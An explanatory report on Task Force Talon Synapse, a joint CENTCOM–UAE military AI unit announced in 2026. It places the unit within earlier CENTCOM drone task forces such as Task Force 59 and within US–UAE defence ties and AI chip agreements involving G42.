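# Task Force Talon Synapse: the joint military AI unit of US Central Command and the United Arab Emirates

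## The two partners and the work they plan to do together

On 28 July 2026, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to set up a joint military artificial intelligence (AI) unit called Task Force Talon Synapse. According to CENTCOM (2026), a team of about 20 Americans and Emiratis with expertise in AI, data and cybersecurity would work from Abu Dhabi, the Emirati capital.

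### Central Command and its powers

The United States runs its military operations through 11 combatant commands, headquarters that each direct forces from several services, such as the army, navy and air force. Four of them have a worldwide function, such as transport or cyber operations. CENTCOM lists the other seven as regional, with outer space counted as a region. CENTCOM's own region covers 21 countries, from Egypt to Kazakhstan and Pakistan, including Iran and the UAE.

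The command has its headquarters at MacDill Air Force Base in Tampa, Florida. It grew out of the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force, which President Jimmy Carter created in March 1980 after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to CENTCOM's official history, President Ronald Reagan made that force a permanent command on 1 January 1983. *US Central Command* (2026), a background paper by the Washington think tank Middle East Institute, describes it as the only regional command in continuous active operations and says it has working security relationships with every country in its region except Iran. On 28 February 2026, the command began Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the war with Iran.

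However, CENTCOM has no units permanently assigned to it. The services recruit, train and equip troops and then provide them to the command, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Orders go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the commander, a four-star officer whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War, so both names appear on official pages.) The current commander is Adm. Brad Cooper. He still held the post in November 2026, when he met the Saudi crown prince in Riyadh, as Jeles (2026) reported in *Saudi crown prince, U.S. military commander discuss defense ties, regional security*.

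Section 164 of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the body of federal law on the armed forces, lets a combatant commander organise his assigned forces as he considers necessary, decide who reports to whom, delegate command functions to subordinates, and use the forces on his assigned missions. He doesn't need to ask permission for each of these decisions, but the president or the secretary can always direct otherwise. The Middle East Institute also lists the power to set up a joint task force for special operations. Forming a team of specialists from people already under his command therefore looks like an ordinary use of his authority, though CENTCOM cited no legal basis in its release.

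A command's missions, its money and any decision to go to war have to come from Washington. Under section 166, the secretary of defense decides which of a command's activities go into a budget proposal to Congress. The statute's examples are joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations. Most of the spending then passes through the army, navy and air force departments, and the Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to directly track what each command spends. The services also manage the large purchasing programmes, so a commander who wants a piece of AI software on every ship and base in the region will usually need a service to buy it.

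Section 164 concerns American forces. It does not put Emirati officers under Cooper's orders or settle which American files they may open. Access to files is decided through foreign disclosure, the US process for determining which military information may go to which foreign government. The two sides need a separate document to cover the partnership as a whole. Capt. Tim Hawkins, a CENTCOM spokesman, said in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* that the first step was to finalise a memorandum of understanding, a written arrangement between governments or agencies that is usually less binding than a treaty.

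### The meaning of "task force"

The phrase "task force" indicates almost nothing about a unit's size. It dates from the 1920s, according to Merriam-Webster's *a brief history of the task force*, and at first meant a temporary grouping of military units under one commander with a definite objective, such as taking an island. An older Department of Defense definition, *task force*, which NATO shares, also covers a semi-permanent organisation with a continuing task, and a part of a fleet. Of these senses, only the fleet one had its own entry in the department's *DOD Dictionary of Military and Associated Terms* (2021) by November 2021, though the dictionary also has an entry for special operations task forces. The department still uses the phrase for units that have nothing to do with ships.

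None of the definitions of a task force sets a minimum or maximum size. CENTCOM itself began as a task force, and another led the coalition campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria from 2014. Talon Synapse has about 20 people. Under the general definitions, a task force needs only one commander and one job, and in July CENTCOM stated the job but named no commander. Of the old senses, the semi-permanent one seems to fit better, since software needs constant correction after its first release and CENTCOM set no end date.

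CENTCOM also called the unit "bilateral", where a newspaper might have written "joint". In American military usage, a joint force combines two or more US military departments, such as the Army and the Navy, so a team from the US Army and the Emirati army would not be joint.

### The Emirates as a military partner

The UAE is a federation of seven principalities, or emirates, with about 10 million residents, nearly 90% of them foreigners. It lies on the southern side of the Gulf, opposite Iran, with which it shares a maritime border. Since the war began, Iran has targeted the UAE more than any other member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab monarchies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026).

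American forces were in the country long before that. They share Al Dhafra Air Base with French forces. According to the Middle East Institute, the base supports air operations and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance missions, and houses a training centre for air and missile defence. Reconnaissance missions produce pictures and sensor recordings, which much military AI relies on, though the United States keeps the recordings from its own aircraft until someone clears them for release. DefenseScoop reported nearly 5,000 American service members in the UAE in July 2026. Katzman (2022), in *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, gave a figure of about 3,500. The increase may reflect the war, or only a different way of counting.

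A 15-year Defense Cooperation Agreement between the United States and the UAE came into force in May 2019. In 2024, Washington also named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a designation for close cooperation. Neither is a mutual defence treaty, so neither obliges the United States to fight on the UAE's behalf.

In the UAE, Abu Dhabi holds most of the authority over security. Its rulers have held the federation's presidency since independence. The current president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, appoints and dismisses ministers, conducts foreign policy and is supreme commander of the armed forces. Those forces became a single body only in 1997, when Dubai disbanded its own. Dubai's ruling family still has a part in defence, and one of its members, Sheikh Hamdan, chaired a meeting of the UAE Defence Council in June 2026, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Hamdan chairs UAE Defence Council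 meeting to boost readiness* (2026).

The Emirati official named in CENTCOM's release is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, National Security Adviser of the UAE and Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi. He appeared under both titles in an October report in The National, *President Sheikh Mohamed meets Saudi Arabia's Minister of Defence in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Cooper commands American forces in one region under orders from Washington, whereas Tahnoon holds a national post and one in the government of the leading emirate, neither of which is a military command.

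### Three areas of work

CENTCOM said the task force would integrate AI applications for intelligence support, the protection of critical infrastructure, and monitoring of the regional security environment. It gave no examples. AI has familiar uses in all three areas, and these give a fair idea of the work, but they are not known to be projects of the task force.

Intelligence support is largely about helping analysts who have too much to read. An analyst might start a shift with several thousand overnight reports and posts in Arabic, Persian and English. Software can translate them, group those about the same event, and put the most urgent at the top. The analyst then reads from the top down and checks the original wherever a translation looks odd. American doctrine also includes a more ambitious approach, activity-based intelligence, in which analysts combine data from many sources to discover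 objects, relationships or behaviours that no single source would reveal.

To build a program that finds objects in images, people first label a large set of pictures, marking, say, every missile launcher. The program learns from these what launchers tend to look like, then marks possible launchers in new pictures and gives each a score. Someone must decide how high a score deserves attention. Suppose ten of 10,000 small squares of satellite imagery contain a launcher, and the program finds nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the empty squares. The analyst receives about 109 alerts, of which only nine are real. Checking 109 squares is far less work than checking 10,000, but a person has to look at all 109 because most of the alerts are false.

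Critical infrastructure means the installations that a country cannot do without, such as power stations, ports, fuel depots and data networks. In the Gulf it includes desalination plants, which turn seawater into drinking water. A desalination plant has cameras and perhaps a radar outside, and computers inside that run the pumps. Software could compare the radar track of a small object with those of birds and known aircraft, and warn the guards of a likely drone. Other software could monitor the plant's network and raise an alarm when an unfamiliar device sends commands to a pump. Both programs detect unusual activity, which may be why CENTCOM wanted people who know cybersecurity as well as people who know AI.

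The Congressional Research Service reports that debris from drones that Emirati defences had intercepted damaged the Habshan gas processing plant twice in 2026. Better detection could have given the staff more time to take cover or shut down equipment, but it would not have stopped the debris.

Monitoring the regional security environment is the vaguest of the three phrases. One example is tracking ships. Merchant ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity, position and course, and a program trained on enough of these broadcasts can learn the usual routes and speeds. It can then flag a tanker that stops in an unusual place or whose signal vanishes, and do the same for aircraft. CENTCOM has some experience with this kind of work. Its naval arm set up Task Force 59 in Bahrain to bring AI and uncrewed craft into maritime operations, as Binnie reports in *5th Fleet sets up task force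 to integrate AI and unmanned assets*.

The war has complicated this example. A silent transponder used to be a fair sign that a ship had something to hide. In 2026 the UAE reportedly told shippers to switch off their transponders to make it harder for Iran to find them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Commercial traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by more than 90%, according to the Middle East Institute. A program trained on peacetime traffic would have treated many law-abiding ships as suspects. Emirati officials would know which ships had gone silent on instruction, while an American analyst in Tampa might not. This possible benefit of the partnership is an inference, but it is more concrete than anything in the announcement.

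The three areas overlap. One image of a drone launch site might count as intelligence, as a warning for a power station and as a change in the regional situation.

### Advice to a person, or a weapon that chooses

The software described above is decision support, which sorts data and suggests conclusions or options to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects a target and attacks without a further human decision once someone has switched it on.

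A decision-support system and an autonomous weapon can use the same image-recognition program. If the program matches a truck to its stored pattern of a missile launcher, a decision-support system shows the match to an analyst, and an officer may order a second look, ignore it, or order a strike. In an autonomous weapon, the match itself triggers the attack. Because the difference lies in what happens after the match, a description of the software alone doesn't show which kind of system is using it.

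All three announced areas concern decision support, since translating reports, warning a plant's guards and flagging odd ship movements each end with a message to a person. CENTCOM's release mentions neither weapons nor targeting. Pulse's *CENTCOM Commander Highlights AI Role in Operation Epic Fury* reports that the commander described a similar role for AI in the war. He said that AI tools analyse large amounts of data quickly so that leaders can decide faster, and that humans still make the final decisions on targeting and the use of force.

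The task force's "intelligence support" could include finding targets for others to strike. The Department of Defense defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, but it counts information that locates a target as a branch of intelligence. Hawkins told DefenseScoop that new AI tools would help CENTCOM remain "a highly effective and lethal fighting force".

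Human decisions can also be bad ones. On the first day of the Iran war, a cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 civilians. The Middle East Institute reports that a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that US forces were probably responsible and that old intelligence data had led to the targeting error. The Institute does not attribute the mistake to AI, but any tool that passes information to a decision-maker can pass on outdated information, and can do so faster than a person.

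People also need time to check the software's output. An analyst with a morning to spare can compare a doubtful translation with the original, but a guard with a few seconds to confirm that an object on the radar is a drone will mostly have to rely on the software.

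## CENTCOM's technology task forces from 2021 to 2026

CENTCOM had been setting up small technology units for almost five years when it announced Talon Synapse. Most worked on drones, so they are an imperfect guide to a team whose main product will be software. But the oldest, the Navy's Task Force 59, also tried to build software that alerts a person to unusual activity, and it too started with about 20 people.

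### Task Force 59 in Bahrain

In 2021 Brad Cooper, then a vice admiral, commanded the US 5th Fleet and US Naval Forces Central Command (NAVCENT), CENTCOM's naval arm, from Bahrain. He had roughly 5,000 miles of coast to watch, from the Suez Canal around the Arabian Peninsula to the northern Gulf. His staff were asked in a two-page white paper to explore what uncrewed craft and AI could add. Hawkins, the 5th Fleet's spokesman at the time, explained in The War Zone's *Navy’s Task Force 59 To Keep Tabs On Iran* that military and university experts then met in Bahrain and recommended a dedicated team. Cooper set up this team, Task Force 59, on 9 September 2021. Its two aims were a better view of activity at sea and stronger deterrence, according to *U.S. 5th Fleet Launches New Task Force to Integrate Unmanned Systems* (Franklin, 2021).

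Early in 2022 the task force had 21 members, ten of them reservists, according to DefenseScoop's *Task Force 59*. The reservists included the chief executive of a cybersecurity company with 1,000 employees and one of Snapchat's first employees. The Navy could hardly have hired them full time, but they would eventually return to their civilian jobs. *Task Force 59 Welcomes New Commander during Ceremony in Jordan* (Gross, 2023) reported that the staff had grown to 30, from seven countries, by March 2023. Two months earlier, Hawkins had listed officers from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. Gulf navies took part in exercises, but none of their officers appeared on his list. Talon Synapse goes further by including Emiratis on its own team.

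Task Force 59 leased its boats instead of designing them. Contractors owned and operated most of them, while the Navy controlled their missions. Capt. Colin Corridan, who took command in March 2023, said in Nextgov's *Navy’s 2-year-old robot task force eyes more AI* (2023) that his team brought commercial products to the Gulf, adjusted them with the sailors who would use them, and handed over those that worked. The task force set the length of its contracts so it could drop products that no longer met its needs.

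This put boats in the water quickly. The task force held its first exercise at sea, with Bahrain's navy, on 26 October 2021, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy's Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* (2023). By October 2023 it had run about 15 types of drone for a total of 55,000 hours. One was the Saildrone Explorer, a surveillance boat that can stay at sea for months. Iranian forces twice tried to seize Saildrones in 2022. They would have gained few secrets, since the task force used commercial, unclassified craft, as Cooper said in Defense One's *As a Groundbreaking Unmanned Task Force Hits Stride* (2023).

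### How a sensor reading became an alert

DefenseScoop's *Navy developing new mesh network of robo-ships* (2022) describes the system as Cooper explained it to reporters in October 2022. An uncrewed boat stays in one stretch of water and records the traffic around it. The software uses these recordings to work out the "pattern of life", the movements that are normal for that place, and compares new movements with it. When one doesn't fit, the boat takes pictures of the vessel and sends them to a Navy command centre, where a person decides what to do. The pictures and the person matter because nobody can tell from an odd movement alone whether a crew is laying mines or repairing the engine.

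The task force built a mesh network to get the pictures to the command centre even if an enemy is jamming communications. Boats, aircraft and ships in the network pass on one another's messages, so data can take another route when one link fails. The task force improved the network every week, testing it with Saudi Arabia, then Jordan, then Israel, then NATO allies off Portugal, as Cooper described in Military Times' *Navy boosting USV presence, network capability in Middle East* (2022). At that point the network reached only as far as the line of sight. In December 2022, during a three-week trial called Digital Horizon, the task force launched a small Flexrotor drone from a US Coast Guard cutter to relay signals from beyond the horizon.

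Staff in the Robotics Operations Center in Bahrain could open the data from cloud storage and combine them with other sources. During Digital Horizon, the task force also used AI to combine data from several uncrewed systems on one screen, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Completes Digital Horizon Event* (2022). Operators could then send a drone for a closer look at something the software had flagged. DefenseScoop's *5th Fleet commander reveals ‘takeaways’ from recent exercise with AI-enabled drones* (2023) reports that Cooper showed a video of this in January 2023.

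How well the alerts worked is less clear. In October 2022, Cooper said that about 8,000 ships were under way in the Gulf and that AI could pick out unusual movements among them, which no human could do. He called the AI "pretty accurate" but gave no error rate. If it wrongly flagged even 1% of those ships, it would raise 80 false alarms. A year later, Corridan told Nextgov that his team was still working to get its AI to identify items of concern and raise alerts. He hoped that one sailor could then control up to 100 drones, instead of the handful possible at the time.

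These two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps the software could already detect an odd course or speed but could not yet recognise what a camera was showing. Corridan's more modest account is probably safer to rely on, because he ran the unit and was speaking later.

In September 2024 parts of the system were still prototypes. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, had hired three companies that January to improve data sharing between uncrewed craft and the AI on board. All three succeeded in their last test, held at Task Force 59, according to DIU's *Department of Defense Successfully Deploys Commercial AI Solutions* (2024). Task Force 59 had boats at sea within two months, but the AI still needed work three years later. Talon Synapse has no boats to demonstrate while its AI is being developed.

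### What lasted and what stalled

Cooper's most ambitious plan was a fleet of 100 uncrewed boats in Middle Eastern waters by the summer of 2023. The United States would provide 20 and its partners the other 80. The Americans had their 20 by January 2023, since NAVCENT could lease them. Bahrain and Kuwait promised boats too, but in 2023 a 5th Fleet spokesman put the total at "about halfway", according to Zawya's *World’s first multinational sea drone set to be deployed*. NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1* (2024) doesn't mention the fleet of 100 in its summary of the unit's work.

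Task Force 59 also had a limited role in the Red Sea crisis, the first that seemed well suited to it. In December 2023 the United States formed a naval coalition to protect ships there from Houthi drones and missiles. Officials told reporters that the task force was not preparing to join, though its technology might help. DefenseScoop's *Tech from Navy’s drone task force could support Operation Prosperity Guardian* (2023) quotes a senior CENTCOM official who called its role "currently bounded".

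In 2022 Bryan Clark, a naval expert at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, liked the task force's recruits but doubted that the Navy could copy a model built on them, and he noted that many such programmes had "come and gone". Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, warned against experimenting for its own sake. By October 2023 Clark was more positive. He thought the unit had shown that commercial boats could do useful surveillance in a difficult place, and that their constant presence had discouraged traffickers and illegal fishermen. But he said leasing boats would not suit combat missions, for which the government would probably have to own them.

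The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the Navy had worked on robotic craft for decades with "limited success" in turning them into purchasing programmes. Navy leaders and their priorities changed often, and robotic craft had to compete for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. GAO did not name Task Force 59, and it finished the work behind the report in March 2025. In December 2025 the Navy opened a new office to bring together 47 separate programmes, according to Navy Times' *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says* (2026).

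Even so, some equipment moved from trials into regular use. By August 2025, the Flexrotor, the drone from the 2022 trial, had flown 94 sorties from six Navy ships, totaling more than 600 hours, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Holds Change of Command Ceremony* (2025). In late March 2026, the task force began fielding the Corsair, a 24-foot uncrewed boat from the Texas company Saronic. That June, one of its Corsairs helped rescue the two crew members of an Army helicopter that had crashed off Oman, according to Defense News' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US Navy* (2026). AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*, an outside analysis, takes such operations as a sign that the unit is moving beyond experiments.

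### Task Forces 99 and 39

The Air Force and the Army soon set up their own versions. The Air Force's Task Force 99 started work in mid-October 2022 at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. According to Lt. Gen. Alexus Grynkewich, the air commander for the Middle East, it was meant to fill surveillance gaps left when the Air Force sent some of its usual reconnaissance aircraft to other regions (*Air Force's Task Force 99 Conducts First Successful Drone Tests*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The unit conducted its first successful drone tests within four months of its launch.

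The unit was small and made some of its own aircraft. In October 2023 its commander said it had begun using the Kestrel, an inexpensive, unarmed 3D-printed drone, in operations (AviationPros, *Air Force Tech Squad in Middle East Expands Mission Into 3D-Printed Drones*, 2023). That same month Grynkewich said the task force was looking at one-way attack drones, which are destroyed when they hit their target (Gordon, *Task Force 99 Exploring ‘One-Way Kinetic Attack’ Drones, AFCENT Boss Says*, 2023). CENTCOM did not have a squadron of them until two years later, when a different task force formed one.

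In March 2024 Task Force 99 tested a method for designing a small drone in minutes, printing it and flying it within 24 hours. The task force was still running flight tests a year later. The Kestrel is the clearest case of a product that reached operations, though the experiments may have taught the Air Force a good deal.

The Army's Task Force 39 began with a broader assignment. In February 2023 it planned to send a soldier around US bases to photograph what troops wore and carried, and its head was interested in delivering blood by drone, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). It later focused mainly on defence against small drones. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Central Prioritizes Innovation with Task Force 39* describes how the task force helped develop training software that Sgt. Mickey Reeve of the Massachusetts National Guard had written from scratch.

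Task Force 39 also worked on Red Sands, a programme to test ways of stopping drones. CENTCOM first wanted a site in Saudi Arabia, then decided to move the programme from place to place, according to The War Zone's *U.S. To Turn Middle East Into Huge Testing Ground For Counter-Drone Tech*. By September 2025, Red Sands had grown into the largest live-fire exercise of its kind in the Middle East, with Saudi forces as partners.

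### The task forces Cooper launched at CENTCOM

Cooper visited that exercise on 16 September 2025 as the new commander of CENTCOM. A week later, CENTCOM (2025) announced the Rapid Employment Joint Task Force, under the command's chief technology officer, Joy Shanaberger. She promised equipment for troops "in 60 days or less" (Maher, 2025, *CENTCOM launching joint task force to accelerate delivery of novel tech*). The task force would take technology such as counter-drone weapons from the services and get it to the region sooner. Its experts came from procurement, logistics and data, which suggests that CENTCOM attributed the delay partly to paperwork and transport.

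Much of this came from Task Force 59 in Bahrain, which had relied on a small specialist staff, off-the-shelf products, quick tests in the region and close work with partners. Cooper kept all of these. Hawkins also moved to CENTCOM, which had chosen another Task Force 59 veteran, Schuyler Moore, as its first chief technology officer before Cooper took over. The big change was in weapons, since Task Force 59 had begun with surveillance, although Cooper said as early as January 2023 that the same systems could support combat.

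On 3 December 2025 CENTCOM announced Task Force Scorpion Strike, the first American squadron of one-way attack drones in the Middle East. Personnel from CENTCOM's special operations headquarters led the effort. The squadron flies the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS), which resembles Iran's Shahed drone and costs about $35,000, according to StratPost's *U.S. CENTCOM Launches Falcon Strike Drone Task Force*. LUCAS can take off from a catapult or a vehicle. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) says it is "designed to operate autonomously", which could mean that it flies a set route to a fixed point or that it chooses a target on arrival.

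On 16 December a LUCAS took off from USS Santa Barbara in the Gulf, the first launch of an attack drone from a US Navy warship. Task Force 59 operated it, according to The Aviationist's *CENTCOM Launches Multinational Attack Drone Task Force ‘Falcon Strike’* (2026). US forces then used one-way attack drones several times in Operation Epic Fury, which began less than three months after the squadron's announcement. The drones let them hit lightly defended targets cheaply and save their expensive weapons.

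On 12 July 2026 three Corsairs carried out the first American attack with sea drones. Their target was a site at the Bandar Abbas naval base where Iran services its ships and submarines. According to The Aviationist (2026), a US official said CENTCOM ran the operation itself, without Task Force 59. The official video ends at the explosions, so it doesn't show the extent of the damage. CENTCOM (2026) later counted the attack among Scorpion Strike's successes, along with the ship launch and the use of drones in Epic Fury. Its account shows that the squadron reached combat quickly but gives no figures for drones fired or targets destroyed, so it doesn't establish how much difference the squadron made.

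The same release on 13 August 2026 announced Task Force Falcon Strike, a multinational version of Scorpion Strike with attack drones for use in the air, on the sea and underwater. Special operations personnel would lead a staff from the United States and the region. CENTCOM had only begun to invite partners and named none. It also did not say who would supply the underwater drones. The Aviationist noted that the command had never acknowledged using such a drone in combat, and that a partner might provide it.

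### Fielding and trials compared

The table measures time from each unit's start or public announcement. This makes Scorpion Strike look faster, because it already had its drones when CENTCOM announced it, and Falcon Strike look slower, because it had no confirmed partners when it was announced.

| Unit | Start or announcement | First notable use | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force 59 | 9 September 2021 | Exercise with Bahrain after 47 days | 20 leased US boats by January 2023; Flexrotor drones on six ships; Corsairs from March 2026 |
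| Task Force 99 | Mid-October 2022 | Kestrel in operations after about a year | Cheap printed drones, many tests |
| Task Force 39 | By early 2023 | Mostly exercises | Counter-drone trials and training software |
| Rapid Employment Joint Task Force | 23 September 2025 | LUCAS at a base in the region after 61 days, under special operations leadership | Faster delivery of equipment from the services |
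| Scorpion Strike | 3 December 2025 | Launch from a warship after 13 days | LUCAS squadron; air and sea drones used in combat |
| Falcon Strike | 13 August 2026 | None by mid-August 2026 | Invitations to partners |

The fastest units used products that companies could already supply. Task Force 59 leased its first boats, and Scorpion Strike had a finished drone. Task Force 99 built more itself and took longer to get something into operations. Six units are too few to prove much, and the war gave the later ones a reason to hurry that the earlier ones lacked. But Talon Synapse could also save time by starting from commercial AI software.

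It also helped that NAVCENT already had people whose job was to watch the sea, and who could tell Task Force 59 within days whether a new tool was any good. Task Force 39, whose work ranged from deployment bags to blood deliveries, had no single user of that kind.

Technology stayed in use after a trial only if someone paid for it. The Navy signed a $392 million production contract for the Corsair in late 2025, and Saronic had built 30 of the boats by the following May, according to AGSI. A Talon Synapse tool that both militaries like may need two buyers, one American and one Emirati.

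Plans that relied on other governments moved more slowly. The Americans met their share of the 100-boat fleet months early, while their partners were still acquiring boats. Talon Synapse has only one partner, which should make coordination easier. But Task Force 59 used unclassified commercial craft, and the images they took were fairly easy to share. Intelligence support in Abu Dhabi will probably require files that neither military can share as freely.

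## Defence and AI ties between the US and the UAE up to July 2026

When CENTCOM announced Talon Synapse, the United States and the UAE had been military partners for more than 30 years and had spent more than a year negotiating over AI chips. Most of the objections in Washington concern the chips. Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati official who sought them, is also the one CENTCOM named in its July release.

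### From the 1994 agreement to Major Defense Partner

The two governments signed a defence cooperation agreement in 1994, a few years after the Gulf War. According to the UAE Embassy in Washington, it provided for joint training and exercises, transfers of advanced weapons, and the storage of American military equipment in the UAE. In a crisis, troops can fly in and collect stored equipment instead of waiting for it to arrive by ship. The agreement that came into force in 2019 updated the 1994 agreement.

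In September 2024 the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status that only India already held. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register, states that the two governments also concluded a framework agreement on defence trade and interoperability, the ability of their forces to operate together. The status allows closer military collaboration, sharing of advanced technology and joint production, according to DefenseScoop, but the two governments still had to decide how to use it.

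On 16 May 2025, during President Donald Trump's tour of the Gulf, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Mohammed Mubarak Al Mazrouei, the Emirati minister of state for defence affairs, signed a letter of intent in Abu Dhabi, according to the Air National Guard and Unipath, a magazine that CENTCOM publishes. A statement quoted by Breaking Defense (2025) described the letter as a commitment to develop a "structured roadmap" for cooperation. Some accounts of the task force, such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *US, UAE Expand Defense Partnership With New AI Task Force*, date the partnership from this letter, although the US had designated the UAE a major defense partner eight months earlier.

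One practical result was that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that had hired companies to improve the AI on Task Force 59's boats, signed a memorandum of understanding with the Tawazun Council, an Emirati government body that handles defence contracts. The memorandum is about meeting military needs with new technology through "non-traditional processes", according to Defence Leaders' *U.S. & U.A.E Deepen Defence Ties*. For DIU, this usually means quick contracts with commercial companies that don't normally sell to the military. An Emirati partner that works the same way could help a small AI team that needs software soon.

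US and UAE officials discussed their defence ties again at a regular meeting in Abu Dhabi on 25 and 26 September 2025. The Department of War's statement, *U.S. and UAE Conduct 9th Joint Military Dialogue*, lists air and missile defence, arms sales and "emerging capabilities development" among the subjects. It also mentions a new partnership between the UAE and the Texas National Guard, and a plan to sign a statement of intent on special operations forces. It does not mention AI, but Cooper and Tahnoon discussed a joint AI task force that same year, so the idea may have developed mainly between CENTCOM and Tahnoon's office rather than between the two defence ministries.

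The Emirati military was also looking for American AI specialists. In 2025 much of the staff of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of technologists, resigned. Brig. Gen. Musallam Al Rashidi, who ran the office of the Emirati supreme commander, read about the resignations in the press and set out to recruit some of the staff. He first contacted an American defence liaison office and then met at least two of the departing workers, according to four former employees quoted in Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI*.

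### Sheikh Tahnoon's companies

Tahnoon is the president's brother and national security adviser. He also chairs a sovereign wealth fund and G42, the UAE's leading AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* (2026). G42 runs data centres in the Middle East and elsewhere. Its sister company in many of these deals is MGX, a state-backed AI investor. American officials who discuss security with Tahnoon are therefore also dealing with the chairman of a company that wants American chips.

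EDGE, a defence group launched in 2019, brings together more than 35 companies in fields such as missiles, cyber technology and homeland security. In November 2025 it signed a preliminary agreement with the American arms company L3Harris on joint research into AI and autonomy (L3Harris, 2025). EDGE has had little part in the dispute over chips, which centres on G42.

G42 once bought servers and other data centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that Washington considers close to China's government, though Huawei denies this. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 would phase out these purchases, according to Fortune (2023).

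A month later Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the Commerce Department to consider G42 for its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods. The committee's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024) cites documents that the committee had reviewed. Gallagher alleged that Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported China's military, and that G42 still had relationships with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI.

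G42 denied any links with the Chinese government or military. *Abu Dhabi's G42 dismisses 'unfounded and irresponsible' report on alleged China ties* (Cabral, 2024) quotes the company as saying that since 2022 its strategy had been to align with American partners and not engage with Chinese companies. That is hard to reconcile with its promising to phase out Huawei only in December 2023, unless G42 took more than a year to carry out the strategy. In February 2024, Xiao told Bloomberg that G42 had sold all its investments in China (BNN Bloomberg, 2024).

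In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). The companies also signed a binding agreement on security and the responsible use of AI, drawn up in consultation with the US and UAE governments (Microsoft, 2024). The Biden administration had held up the investment until G42 made concessions, including a promise to remove Huawei's equipment, according to *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China.

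The White House's reasons were partly military. Tarun Chhabra, a Biden adviser, said Washington wanted trustworthy digital infrastructure in countries with a strong American military or economic presence, according to Fortune (2024). He was more worried about a country that hosts American forces but runs its data centres on Chinese equipment than about one that buys from Microsoft. Trump's later policy offered the UAE much more but kept the same basic exchange, in which the UAE got American technology in return for keeping its distance from China.

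### The chip agreements of 2025

In May 2025, just before President Trump's Gulf tour, the US Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit exports of advanced chips by country. The government had never enforced the rule. Older rules still required a licence to send any advanced chips to the UAE.

In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE announced an AI partnership that included a campus of data centres that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The first large project was Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre. The Emirati ambassador in Washington listed G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

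The plan allowed the UAE to buy up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. American companies would manage 400,000 of these in the UAE, and the other 100,000 would go directly to G42, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. G42's share became the hardest part to settle, because those chips would be controlled by a company chaired by a foreign security official rather than by one that answers to American courts, such as Microsoft.

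The White House said the UAE had committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief. Diversion means that goods sold to an approved buyer end up with someone else. But eight Senate Democrats, including Elizabeth Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to the administration on 19 May that the Emirati and Saudi deals lacked protections against diversion to China, as reported in Export Compliance Daily's *More Democratic Lawmakers Criticize US AI Deals With UAE, Saudis* (2025).

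Some administration officials had similar doubts. By July they were holding up the chips and debating whether to sell to G42 at all, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Middle East Eye. In October the Commerce Department reportedly approved a first export worth billions of dollars, but none of it was for G42. In November it authorised 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that this was far below the 100,000 a year that G42 had wanted. The department attached security and reporting requirements to the sale.

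In January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains, including those for chips and critical minerals. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates* (2026) said that "strong safeguards" and shared standards would protect the technology. Membership brought Emirati companies into regular contact with American officials. G42, its affiliate Core42 and MGX joined the Emirati delegation to the group's June summit in Washington, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

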